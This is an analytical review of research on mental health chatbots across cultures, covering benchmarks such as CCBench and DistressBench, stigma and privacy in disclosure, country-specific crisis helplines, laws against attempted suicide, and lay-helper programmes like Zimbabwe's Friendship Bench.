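Participants repeatedly described the patient and the family as one unit. A woman in Lima said clinic staff turn away older people who come alone and ask them whether they have no children. A participant in Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, explained that many women move in with their husband's parents when they marry. The older generation there gave birth at home and may see no need for a health centre. A pregnant woman in such a household who asks a chatbot about a check-up may therefore need both medical facts and help persuading her mother-in-law.

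Peters and colleagues conclude that a chatbot may in effect be advising several people, even when only one of them is typing. They also argue that culture is hard to separate from money and infrastructure. In their example, a chatbot tells someone with asthma to buy an electric air filter, but the person's house has no glass in its windows and often loses power. The user would conclude that the chatbot knows nothing about life there, although no norm is involved. Advice to "take a day for yourself" may fail for the same reason if the user would lose a day's pay.

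The workshops covered health in general, so they are only indirect evidence about emotional support. Because the stories were invented, they show what participants find plausible but not how common it is. All the participants spoke Spanish, which excludes people who speak only Indigenous languages, of which Peru has 48.

### When the family is the source of harm

Telling a chatbot to favour family harmony whenever a user seems to come from Peru or India would replace one error with its opposite. Workshop participants in Huancayo also said that husbands and in-laws often stop women from going to the doctor. If a woman in that position asks about seeking care, advice to discuss it with her family first leaves the decision to the people who are blocking her.

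An appeal to family duty could also have harmed the woman in Rakai whose husband mistreated her, or the women in rural Bangladesh who traced their distress to their position in the family.

Mina, a bisexual woman in South Korea interviewed by Song and colleagues, preferred advice from outside her culture. Her parents' discriminatory remarks about LGBTQ people stressed her, and she expected ChatGPT to be more inclusive because of its "American context". A version of ChatGPT adapted to average Korean opinion might have been worse for her.

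People can also belong to more than one culture. Firuza, a Central Asian woman living in South Korea, told the interviewers that she needed two psychologists. One understood how people in her home country think about distress, and the other understood the country where she now lived.

Current models may already be prone to this kind of stereotyping. Jeripity Venkata added one sentence naming a country, such as "I am from India", to the English dilemmas. The average rating was 4.23 when the messages named no country, 3.05 for India, 3.50 for China, Japan and Mexico, 3.78 for Nigeria, and 4.40 for Germany. Naming a country had made little difference when researchers asked older models to pick symptoms for imagined patients, but here it seems to have changed the advice a great deal.

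These figures are tentative because each average covers only 30 replies. Jeripity Venkata also told the rating models which country the user came from, so some of the drop may reflect those models' assumptions about India. Still, the user's problem stayed the same, and nothing in it showed whether this Indian user shared the values that most Indians supposedly hold.

### How little a user's country reveals

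The largest early comparison of what people tell chatbots in different countries found only small differences. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* (Chin, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed 152,783 English messages sent to SimSimi between 2016 and 2020 that contained words such as "sad" or "depress". SimSimi is an entertainment chatbot that searches a database of replies taught by its users. About 56,600 of the messages came from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and about 96,200 from India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand.

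For part of the analysis, the researchers took one message from each of 21,156 users in the three Western countries, and from the same number in Malaysia and the Philippines. Software counted words in 24 categories. Words for sadness made up 28.6% of the Asian messages and 28.1% of the Western ones, while words about mental health made up 1.9% and 3.4%, respectively.

Most of these differences are statistically significant, but with so many messages even a trivial difference would be. The effect size is about 0.02 for sadness and 0.14 for mental health. Only one of the 24 differences has an effect size above 0.2. The Asian users used more words about the present, and English was presumably a second language for many of them.

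Chin and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort the messages by topic. The Asian users asked for help or relief slightly more often (8.2% against 6.8%), and the Western users expressed hopeless or negative thoughts about themselves more often (11.4% against 8.7%). The classifier was right only about two thirds of the time, so gaps this small could come from its mistakes. The search terms would also have missed anyone who wrote only about "tension".

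Chin and colleagues did not measure what advice people wanted, although later work has cited their study as if they had. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support* (Sangha, Partridge and Raeside, 2026) credits the study with showing that users in the five Asian countries prefer solutions that promote family harmony, while Western users seek solutions. But the study found no significant difference in how often the two groups mentioned family, and the Asian users asked for help more often than the Western users.

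Chin and colleagues suggested that chatbots for Eastern users could avoid taboo topics such as death and sexuality, because those users mentioned them less. Words about death made up 0.08% of the Asian messages and 0.14% of the Western ones. The suggestion is risky because someone in Manila who is thinking about suicide needs a chatbot that can talk about death, whatever the average user there writes.

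### Measuring whether models notice a user's norms

If a user's country is a poor guide, a model could instead use what the user has said before. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), built at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, tests this ability with 60 invented users, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese.

The researchers took norms about health from a database of cultural profiles and linked each one to the values behind it. A random draw then gave every persona a score for each value, +1 if the persona holds it and −1 if not. The average of the relevant values determines how the persona treats a norm:

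Norm score = sum of the value scores ÷ number of values

A persona follows a norm if the score is above zero and avoids it if the score is below zero. A score of zero means the persona is neutral, and the norm doesn't count in the test.

Take an Afghan persona who holds the value of family duty (+1) but not that of religious adherence (−1). Three of the 13 Afghan norms would work out like this:

| Norm | Values behind it | Norm score | Result |
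|---|---|---|---|
| Judges health by being able to perform family duties | Family duty (+1) | 1 | Follows |
| Lets a husband or father decide about treatment | Family duty (+1), religious adherence (−1) | 0 | Neutral |
| Eats halal food and expects advice to fit | Religious adherence (−1) | −1 | Avoids |

Two personas from the same culture can therefore want opposite things, which is a real advance on tests that treat all Afghans alike.

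OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 conversations between each persona and an AI assistant to serve as the persona's chat history. The persona never names a culture or religion, but may use a greeting such as "Namaste", mention halal food or repeatedly defer to an elder. The model under test receives one persona's history and one of 52 health questions from online forums. With 60 personas, there are 3,120 combinations.

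To score a reply, GPT-5.2 writes a checklist with one recommendation for each norm the persona follows or avoids, then judges which recommendations the reply satisfies. The follow rate is the share of recommendations satisfied for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the same share for norms the persona avoids. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

When GPT-5.2 could read the earlier conversations, it had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%. Its score is the harmonic mean of these rates, which is 0.115, compared with an ordinary average of 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a model cannot score well just by ignoring culture.

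| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.065 |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

(For the question alone, the paper prints a score of 0.036, but its own formula gives 0.065.)

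The avoid rate was already 47.3% when GPT-5.2 had no information about the user. A standard answer about headaches doesn't mention halal food, so it suits a persona who doesn't want halal advice. The 18 conversations raised the avoid rate by only 4.4 points and the follow rate by 3.0, which suggests that GPT-5.2 made little use of them.

GPT-5.2's score rose only to 0.309 even when the researchers told it exactly which norms a persona followed and avoided, so identifying the norms is only part of the difficulty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in this condition, at 0.318.

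Stating the norms raised some models' follow rates but lowered their avoid rates. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, the follow rate rose from 4.4% to 23.7%, while the avoid rate fell from 46.0% to 27.7%. Meta's Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in the same directions. This may be because a model given a list of norms starts applying them to people who reject them. If so, extra cultural information would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

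### Reasons to doubt the scores

Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the low follow rates to a "Western default" in the models. That is plausible, but the benchmark would produce low follow rates even for very good advice. The average Chinese persona has nearly 16 norms that count, each with its own recommendation. These can include avoiding appointments on dates containing a 4 and balancing "hot" and "cold" foods. A doctor answering a question about a rash would not work through all 16, and few patients would want one to.

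The judging is also weak. Two people checked 50 replies and agreed with each other 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. Two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 was also instructed to lean towards "no" when a reply was ambiguous, which lowers the scores further. It wrote the conversations and the checklists, and it judged its own replies. These flaws affect every row of the table, so the small difference the conversations made is more believable than the rates themselves.

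The personas differ from real people in ways that matter for advice. Their values are chosen independently at random, so they may combine beliefs that rarely go together. Each value is also either held or not, so the benchmark can't represent indifference. Someone who isn't religious may not care whether food is halal, but the benchmark would record her as avoiding halal food.

Following a local norm is not always good care. Some of the Chinese and Vietnamese norms describe people who stop taking a prescribed medicine as soon as they feel better. The Burmese and Nepali lists include putting off help until symptoms are severe, and a chatbot that went along with this could seriously harm someone whose depression was getting worse. A good clinician would ask about the habit, show respect for the reasons behind it and explain the danger. A checklist could reward either that response or simple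 agreement, depending on how GPT-5.2 worded the recommendation.

The benchmark also assumes that people follow norms because they share the values behind them. A woman who lets her husband decide about her treatment because she fears him would look like one who trusts his judgement, so a model could earn a point by helping him decide for both of them.

The questions cover 12 health topics, one of which is mental health. None of the six cultures is from Africa, Latin America or the Arab world, so the scores are a poor guide to how a model would advise Umar in Nigeria or a woman in Huancayo.

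There appear to be no published CCBench scores for models newer than those in the original paper. Jeripity Venkata did test GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5.2, on dilemmas, and GPT-5.4's advice shifted towards the group when users named their country. This shows that a newer model responds to a country label, which is easier than working out a person's values from conversation and more likely to produce stereotypes.

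Peters and colleagues doubt that any system could learn every culture well enough to match each user. They ask instead what a chatbot would be like if it began from humility and learned about people by talking with them, but they did not build or test one. CCBench could not test such a chatbot because the model gives a single answer and cannot ask a question and use the reply. A fairer test would let the model ask questions, and would include users who speak warmly of their family at first and only later mention that someone at home hits them.

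## Stigma, privacy and what follows when a user discloses distress

A chatbot can respond only to what people tell it, and people often leave out what matters most. A student in Lahore who has thought about suicide, for example, may be ashamed to type it or worry that her brother will pick up the phone and read it, and she doesn't know what the chatbot will do next. Telling it will help her only if nobody who could harm her sees the message and the reply directs her to help that is available in Pakistan.

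### Stigma and legal penalties

Stigma is disapproval attached to mental illness. Public stigma comes from other people, such as parents who call off a wedding because the bride has seen a psychiatrist. Self-stigma comes from the person affected, who may think that needing help makes them weak. Some countries also penalize attempted suicide by law, even when the person feels no shame and has a sympathetic family.

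Self-stigma, public stigma and discriminatory laws each need a different remedy. A kind reply may ease a user's self-stigma, but it won't change her neighbours' opinions or the law. Privacy protects her from her neighbours' judgement but doesn't relieve her own shame. In many Arab societies, public stigma also falls on relatives. El Hajj and colleagues describe a fear of *ayb*, or shame, and of damage to the family's reputation, so a woman may keep quiet to protect her sisters as much as herself.

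### Why a chatbot can be easier to approach than a clinic

A chatbot seems more private than a clinic, which has a waiting room, a receptionist, a bill and a file with the patient's name on it. In a small town, somebody may also notice who goes in. El Hajj and colleagues cite a study of young women in Lebanon who used chatbots for sensitive health concerns. Avoiding embarrassment was a main reason for 43.4% of them, and fear of judgement for 33.3%. The women were not patients, and "sensitive health concerns" covers more than mental health, but the appeal is probably similar.

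Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025) studied this choice among young people in India. They surveyed 362 students aged 12 to 23, in English, and interviewed 14 people aged 14 to 20 by video call. Each interviewee picked one of six imagined problems, such as struggling to get into university, searched online for help with it, and then discussed it with a prototype chatbot. The researchers had built the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and instructed it to give short, supportive replies.

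Only 12% of the students said they would feel inadequate if they went to therapy, but about 40% worried about how other people would react. (The paper gives both 39.2% and 41%.) Public stigma seems to be a bigger obstacle for these students than self-stigma, and 11 of the 14 interviewees called it a major barrier. Nearly two thirds of the students described their parents as supportive, yet about as many rarely or never discussed mental health with their family. Only one interviewee felt comfortable telling a parent. Another avoided official support so that there would be no record of it, knowing their parents would disapprove.

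Among the students, 71% had never used a mental health service and 27% had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or problems. Four fifths of those chatbot users found it helpful, but this is about 80 people judging their own experience, with no comparison. One interviewee preferred a chatbot when friends or family seemed judgemental, but another saw no point in confiding in a machine that doesn't understand feelings.

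Two thirds of the students were female, most lived in cities and 94% preferred to use English, so the results don't describe Indian adolescents in general. Students who answer a survey about mental health may also be less ashamed of the subject than their classmates. The interviews suggest that attitudes are harsher in the countryside, where one participant said people dismiss mental health problems as "just overthinking".

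People also choose chatbots for reasons other than anonymity. El Hajj and colleagues cite a survey of 21 Arab countries in which people in distress were more likely than others to use AI for health questions, and they take this as a sign that formal care feels out of reach. Shame could explain this, but so could cost and a lack of services, which put care out of reach in Lebanon. A free chatbot would attract people who can't afford or find care even if nobody around them disapproved of mental illness.

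### Whether private use reduces stigma or only avoids it

A chatbot that lets people get support without anyone knowing may leave stigma unchanged. El Hajj and colleagues warn that private use could even reinforce the idea that mental illness is a secret. Their worry makes sense for public stigma, because conversations that relatives and neighbours never see can't change their minds. And if everyone who is depressed confides only in a chatbot, each of them will go on thinking that nobody else on their street is depressed.

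People can feel ashamed of sharing distress even with a chatbot. One of the Indian interviewees used ChatGPT to calm down, but sometimes deleted the conversations afterwards out of embarrassment about what they had shared.

The evidence that chatbots reduce stigma mainly concerns self-stigma. One interviewee said the prototype had reassured them that it was okay to feel this way, which ChatGPT had not. Hearing this repeatedly could plausibly make someone less ashamed. Sehgal and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot could help an adolescent find the words to tell a parent. Such disclosures might in time affect public stigma too, but Sehgal and colleagues did not test this.

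Sehgal and colleagues asked about stigma only once, so they can't tell whether using a chatbot changed it. A trial could settle the question by measuring public stigma and self-stigma separately, before and after chatbot use, and by recording whether users later told anyone about their distress. For now, the evidence better supports the view that chatbots help users avoid stigma than the view that they reduce it. The WHO chatbot STARS similarly avoids diagnostic terms, which makes help easier to accept without challenging what people think of the diagnoses.

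Avoiding stigma can still matter a great deal. A woman whose in-laws would throw her out if they knew about her depression can't wait for their attitudes to improve before she gets help.

### Stigma in a model's own answers

A chatbot's replies could also add to a user's shame, because some of the text that language models learn from treats mental illness as disgraceful. The share of such text may differ between languages.

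In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 the same stigma questionnaires in English and Chinese. They put each statement to each model 100 times per language and averaged the ratings. The table shows six of their seven measures, and higher scores mean more stigma.

| What the statements are about | GPT-4o, Chinese | GPT-4o, English | Qwen3, Chinese | Qwen3, English |
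|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people believe about depression (1–6) | 2.73 | 2.21 | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| The respondent's own view of depression (1–6) | 1.55 | 1.33 | 2.44 | 2.00 |
| How most people treat former patients (1–7) | 3.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| The respondent's own view of mental illness (1–7) | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.53 | 4.38 |
| Shame about seeking help (1–5) | 2.86 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
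| Attitudes of health professionals | 2.20 | 1.75 | 2.56 | 2.40 |

GPT-4o's scores were higher in Chinese on every measure. The effect size was 1.09 for shame about seeking help and 0.57 for what most people believe about depression, but only 0.06 for the view of mental illness the model gave as its own. Most of Qwen3's differences were smaller, and it showed none on the treatment of former patients.

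Xu and Hu set the models to give their most likely answer, so the 100 repeats should be nearly identical. The standard deviations then mostly reflect how much the ratings vary between statements, whereas in a trial they reflect how much people differ. An effect size of 0.57 here is therefore not a "medium" difference between two groups of people.

A higher score is also not always evidence of prejudice. The statements in the first row of the table are about what most people believe. If people with depression face more stigma in China, as the research that Xu and Hu cite suggests, a higher score in Chinese may be accurate. On statements about the model's own view, such as whether depression is a sign of weakness, GPT-4o stayed near "strongly disagree" in both languages. The largest difference comes from statements such as "I would feel inadequate if I went to a therapist", which don't apply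 to a language model because it can't see a therapist.

Xu and Hu also tested the models on two practical tasks. In the first, the models read conversations about Avery, a fictional person with mental health difficulties, and judged whether they were stigmatising. GPT-4o found 47% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 43% in Chinese, while Qwen3 found 55% and 44%.

In the second task, the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Overall accuracy was low and barely depended on the language (45% in English and 43% in Chinese for GPT-4o), but GPT-4o and Qwen3 underrated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3 the figures were 46 and 17. In a real service, underrating could mean that someone with severe depression gets breathing exercises. However, translation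 software produced the Chinese posts, and flatter wording may explain some of the difference. A second translation method gave broadly the same pattern, with effects of different sizes.

The comparison between these two models suggests that the questionnaires don't predict how a model will behave. GPT-4o's questionnaire scores changed more between languages on most measures, but Qwen3 lost more of its ability to spot stigma in Chinese (10.5 percentage points, against 3.9 for GPT-4o). Two models are too few to settle the matter, and neither task required a model to reply to someone in distress. To test such replies, researchers could send the same disclosures in both languages and ask bilingual clinicians to rate the responses for blame, warmth and encouragement to seek help. Although Xu and Hu's results don't show that a chatbot's Chinese replies shame anyone, they are a good reason to check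 those replies in the meantime.

### Who else can see a disclosure

Users often fear most that the people they live with will read their conversations. If a woman uses her husband's phone, he can open the conversation. Even if he doesn't, an icon labelled "Depression Help" or a notification on the lock screen would reveal that she is seeking help. A password protects the text but may prompt him to ask what she is hiding. Safety features can also expose her. When ChatGPT's systems detect possible distress, they may show a message such as "Help is available", which anyone looking at the screen can read.

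Even among well-off students, not everyone owns a smartphone. In the Indian survey, 94% used the internet frequently but only 82% had their own smartphone, so at least 12% went online often without one. Some of them may have used a laptop, and others a relative's phone. Privacy also affects whether people choose to type or speak. Only 6% of the students preferred voice alone, and one interviewee was happy to text a chatbot in public but would speak to it only in their own room. But people who can't read or write well may need voice, and they may also be less likely to have their own room.

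Registration can put people off before they have written anything. One interviewee gave up on a chatbot when it asked for a phone number. Sehgal and colleagues point out that such a requirement may exclude people in unsafe homes. All 14 interviewees also wanted the chatbot to keep past conversations in some form, which conflicts with privacy. The researchers recommend that a chatbot store nothing by default, but let users save, download and delete conversations and lock them with a passcode.

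India's 2023 data protection law requires verifiable parental consent for users under 18. Sehgal and colleagues regard the law as consistent with adolescents' wish for privacy, but the consent rule could defeat that wish, because a 16-year-old who hides her distress from her parents would have to ask their permission to use the tool. The researchers suggest a guest mode that collects as little data as possible, which might reduce the problem if regulators accept it.

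The company that runs a chatbot may see a disclosure too. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can alert someone close to the user. According to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature*, a trained person reviews every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. The review should prevent some false alarms, but it also means a stranger considers the case. The feature could save a life if the contact is a loyal friend, but it could be dangerous if a user has felt obliged to name the husband or father who is causing her distress.

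Data protection law determines what a company may do with such conversations and what users can do if it misuses them. El Hajj and colleagues list general data protection laws in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and Egypt, but describe Lebanon's rules as fragmented. None of the countries they reviewed has rules specifically for mental health chatbots. Many of the most popular assistants belong to foreign companies outside the national health system, so it is unclear who would be responsible for any harm. A user in Beirut whose account of a suicide attempt leaked might have no obvious place to complain.

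### Recognising a crisis without offering the right help

If the student in Lahore does write, and nobody else reads it, the chatbot has to get her to someone who can help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 leading language models do this. The researchers work at Scale AI, a US company that supplies data for training and testing AI systems. The benchmark has 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, with users' messages written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

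Each conversation has a checklist of about ten criteria. A language model drafted most of them, and a clinician then rewrote those drafts. The criteria cover seven areas, including recognising the crisis, calming the situation and pointing to help, and each has a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it satisfies as a percentage of the total weight. Three language models grade the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

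The best model satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Models were better at avoiding mistakes than at taking action. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria for not moralising and 94.5% for avoiding harmful statements, but only 70.3% for pointing to help and 46.0% for calming the situation. A test that checks only whether a model refuses harmful requests would miss these weaknesses.

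Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis, and counted how often it missed at least one criterion for pointing to help:

Recognition–action gap = recognised conversations with a missed resource action ÷ all recognised conversations = 12,824 ÷ 36,337 = 35.3%

The totals are large because each of the 25 models went through the conversations three times. The gap was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

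The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found that the model still offered some route to a person who could help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. The guidance was usually incomplete or generic. The model offered no route in 5.5%, which would be about 2% of all the conversations that models had recognised as crises. The scoring is strict because it counts only the final reply. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier and did not repeat it.

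The scores also favour long replies. The top model's median reply was 747 words, more than twice the typical length, and the model fell from first place to seventh when scores were adjusted for length. Long replies may contain more useful information, but they are hard to read on a small phone in a second language. One of the Indian interviewees said that longer chatbot replies made the reader more anxious.

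### What an English-only test leaves unknown

DistressBench can't show whether models recognise a crisis in Luganda or romanised Hindi, where they may miss warning signs that they would catch in English. It also can't show whether the gap between recognition and action is wider in those languages, and even a direct measurement of the gap could mislead. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 crises in English, with a gap of 35%, and 50 of 100 in Luganda, with a gap of 20%. The gap is smaller in Luganda, but the model would give complete guidance to about 58 people in English and only 40 in Luganda, because it would have failed to recognise half of the crises in Luganda.

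Translating the conversations would not be enough to fix this, because the checklists assume US crisis services. Rein and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safety elsewhere. Clinicians would have to decide what a complete answer to a user in Kampala looks like when there is no equivalent of the American 988 line, or when the nearest psychiatrist is several hours away by bus. Advice to call emergency services is usually right in Ohio, but in other countries the call might bring no one, or it might bring the police.

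In August 2026 Anthropic announced funding for independent evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, reports that the company offered $5 million, with typical grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams. Recipients must release their evaluations as open source, and Anthropic can't veto or delay their findings. Applications closed on 21 September. Anthropic's guidance for such evaluations mentions slang, crisis resources and cultural norms, but regional and linguistic variation is only one of several marks of quality it lists, so the grants could still produce mostly English tests. An earlier scheme, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications.

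### Helplines that match the user's country

One of the Indian interviewees found a helpline, apparently through a web search, but it was for California. Chatbots have made similar mistakes. Vota describes research at ELLIS Alicante, an institute in Spain, that tested leading models on crisis messages from 12 datasets. The models sometimes gave answers that were generic or unsuited to the user's location, and they did worst on messages about self-harm.

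Two large companies have since tried to solve this with a directory. OpenAI works with ThroughLine, a firm that maintains lists of crisis services, to show helplines based on the user's location, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations with the helplines. Anthropic uses ThroughLine for a banner on Claude.ai that offers a chat with a trained professional, a phone line or other services in the user's country. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises more than 1,500 verified services in over 170 countries, which the firm says it maintains daily.

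This is better than relying on phone numbers from a model's training data, and it should make the California error much rarer in these two products. But 1,500 services in 170 countries is an average of about nine per country, for 24 kinds of crisis ranging from suicide to scams. Rich countries probably have more than their share. A listing also doesn't guarantee that someone will answer at night or speak the caller's language. A Nepali construction worker in Qatar needs a helpline that he can reach from Qatar and that answers in Nepali, but his location doesn't indicate which language he speaks.

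Smaller developers have to make their own arrangements. The banner Anthropic describes is part of its own website, so a charity in Malawi that builds a chatbot on a language model would presumably need to find local services, check them and keep the list up to date. This is easier in India than in most countries because Tele-MANAS, a free national line, operates around the clock in several languages. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that chatbots let users reach it with a single tap.

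Where no crisis line exists, even a correct referral may not get the user any help. In countries with hardly any psychiatrists, advice to "see a mental health professional" is of little use. The tool would do better to ask first what help the user can reach today. It could then suggest a general hospital, a nurse or a trusted friend who can stay with them, and help them plan how to get through the night.

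### Where attempted suicide is a crime

In some countries a person who seeks help after a suicide attempt risks prosecution. Counts vary with the date and the definition. WHO found at least 23 such countries in 2023. The campaign group United for Global Mental Health (UnitedGMH, 2024) counted 25, with typical sentences of one to three years. LifeLine International, a network of helplines, counted 52 by including countries where the law is unclear. About 25 is still a reasonable estimate for late 2026, although the list keeps changing.

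The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2026) describes countries both removing and imposing penalties for attempted suicide. Ghana and Malaysia repealed their laws in 2023. Kenya's High Court ruled in January 2025 that the country's law was unconstitutional, but parliament has not yet repealed it. Jordan introduced prison terms of up to six months in 2022 for attempts in public places. Pakistan repealed its penalties in 2022, but the Federal Shariat Court restored them in May 2026, and an appeal is under way. The student in Lahore would therefore need to follow the case to know whether attempting suicide is a crime.

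In Nigeria, attempted suicide can still lead to a year in prison, or up to five in Jigawa state, according to The Standard's *Nigeria rethinks criminalisation of suicide*. Ghanaian Times' *Nigeria moves to end jail terms for attempted suicide* (2026) reports that President Bola Tinubu asked parliament in November to replace punishment with medical support. Unless parliament agrees, someone in Lagos who tells a chatbot that she tried to kill herself last month is confessing to an offence. Suicidal thoughts are not covered by these laws, but a frightened user may not know that and may hide her thoughts as well as any attempts.

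IASP argues that laws against attempting suicide deter people from seeking help and do nothing to prevent suicide. It cites a comparison of 20 countries that punish attempts with 20 similar countries that do not, which found no good evidence that suicide rates were lower where attempts were punished. The claim that these laws deter people from seeking help rests more on testimony, for example from survivors in Ghana and Kenya who described police at hospital bedsides. IASP acknowledges that more research is needed on how a law affects help-seeking when the police rarely enforce it. Its position is still convincing, because someone deciding whether to call an ambulance cannot know whether the police will enforce the law against her.

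The same chatbot referral carries different risks in different countries. OpenAI's help page says that a crisis line may, in rare cases of immediate danger, involve emergency services, and advises users to check each line's terms. That is a sensible precaution in London, but a user in Lagos also needs to know whether "emergency services" includes the police, and should not have to read terms and conditions during a crisis to find out. A directory could record each helpline's policy on contacting the police so that a chatbot could tell users before they call.

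## Peer support and lay helpers

Most mental health chatbots are modelled on a private conversation between a person with a problem and an expert they don't otherwise know. People also turn to friends, elders, faith groups and neighbours, who may know the family and can do more than talk. Peer support is help from people who share the user's experience or social position, such as other new mothers. A lay helper is someone without a clinical degree who is trained and supervised to provide psychological support.

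Neither communal nor private help is specific to one region. Alcoholics Anonymous, perhaps the best-known peer support group, began in Ohio, while many of the Indian students in a study by Sehgal and colleagues wanted privacy from the people closest to them. Community help can also fail. In AfricaNewsAnalysis' *An African-built AI is making mental health support more accessible* (2026), the Nigerian entrepreneur Esther Eruchie recalls that her father at first refused to accept that her mother's depression was a medical condition, so her mother went to churches and prayer homes instead.

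### The Friendship Bench

Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench is one of the best-studied lay-helper programmes. The psychiatrist Dixon Chibanda started it in Harare after state violence left many people there homeless. According to Health Policy Watch's *How A Wooden Bench And 14 Grandmothers Helped Transform Mental Health Care* (2026), the grandmothers who worked with Chibanda challenged his medical training and pushed him to put people's stories before their symptoms.

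The help follows a set order:

1. Clinic staff refer someone, or she comes on her own. A lay health worker asks her 14 questions about local symptoms of distress. In the main trial, people with a score of nine or more could take part.
2. The two sit on a bench outside the clinic, and the client talks about what is troubling her. The programme calls this "opening up the mind", a phrase that Abas, Bowers and colleagues (2016), in *‘Opening up the mind’*, use as their title.
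3. The client picks one problem, such as unpaid school fees, and they list possible solutions together.
4. She chooses a solution and plans exact steps, for example asking the headteacher on Monday whether she can pay monthly.
5. She tries the plan and comes back to discuss how it went. There are up to six sessions, and at least half of the trial's participants attended five or more.

The Friendship Bench programme adapted problem-solving therapy for Zimbabwe. Like a chatbot session, the therapy is a one-to-one conversation. The main differences are that the helper is a local woman, they meet on a bench next to a clinic, and the conversation focuses more on changing a situation than on changing thoughts. That focus would suit the women in rural Bangladesh who traced their tension to debt.

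*Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) reports the pilot, in which lay workers were trained for only eight days. After six to eight weeks, people who attended at least three sessions had 4.8 fewer symptoms than when they started. Some would have improved anyway, because people often seek help when they feel worst.

A randomised trial addressed this problem. *The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers drew 24 clinics at random from 42 in Harare and randomised whole clinics rather than individual patients. The review *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* summarises the trial's results, which came out in 2016. After six months, people at the bench clinics scored 4.86 points lower on the 14-question scale than those who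 received enhanced usual care. Depression was 6.36 points lower and anxiety 5.73 points lower, each on its own scale. The benefit was similar for participants who had thoughts of suicide.

A gap of nearly five points out of 14 is large. Participants knew which kind of help they had received, and some may have answered more favorably after weeks with a friendly helper, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

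*A guide to selecting psychological interventions* lists a 2023 trial of the Friendship Bench among people with HIV in Zimbabwe. After 12 months, depression, local symptoms of distress and adherence to HIV medicine had improved no more in the Friendship Bench group than in the comparison group. Poor attendance can't be the reason, since 88% of participants attended all six sessions. An early benefit may have faded, since the follow-up was twice as long as in the 2016 trial, or the comparison group may have improved too.

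The same guide reports lower depression after other lay-delivered therapies in India, Nepal and Uganda, so the case for lay helpers doesn't depend on one programme. *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention*, a systematic review, found strong evidence that the Friendship Bench is acceptable and feasible, but all seven of its studies took place in Zimbabwe.

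In *The Friendship Bench as a brief psychological intervention with peer support*, Fernando, Brown and colleagues (2021) describe a pilot in which village health workers took the programme to rural women's homes, visiting every week for six weeks. The women also joined a peer support group. A home visit saves the journey to a clinic but may be harder to hide from a husband or mother-in-law.

### Peer support across countries on TalkLife

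TalkLife is an online platform where people post about their distress, usually under a pseudonym, and anyone can reply. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums*, Pendse, Niederhoffer and Sharma (2019) studied posts from 2012 to 2018 by 10,532 users in India and 3,370 each in Malaysia and the Philippines. They compared these with a random sample from the whole platform, which mostly came from English-speaking Western countries.

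Between 14% and 18% of opening posts from the three Asian countries contained clinical language, against 22% in the comparison sample. The list of clinical words was very broad, and "sleep", "night" and "pain" were among the most frequent matches, so the figures are a poor measure of how often people used words like "depression". Contact with foreign users made no difference, as active users from the three countries used about as much clinical language in their fortieth post as in their first.

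Users also tended to reply to people from their own country, although TalkLife listed posts only by time. After allowing for time zones, Pendse and colleagues found that the share of Indians in conversations started by Indians was 7.6 times what chance would produce. Indians were also three times as likely as chance would predict to write the first reply. This figure is more reliable because it can't include the person who started the conversation. At busy hours, the ratios were about 4 for Malaysians and 1.4 for Filipinos. The average ratios for both groups were in the hundreds, but a few conversations at quiet hours distorted them.

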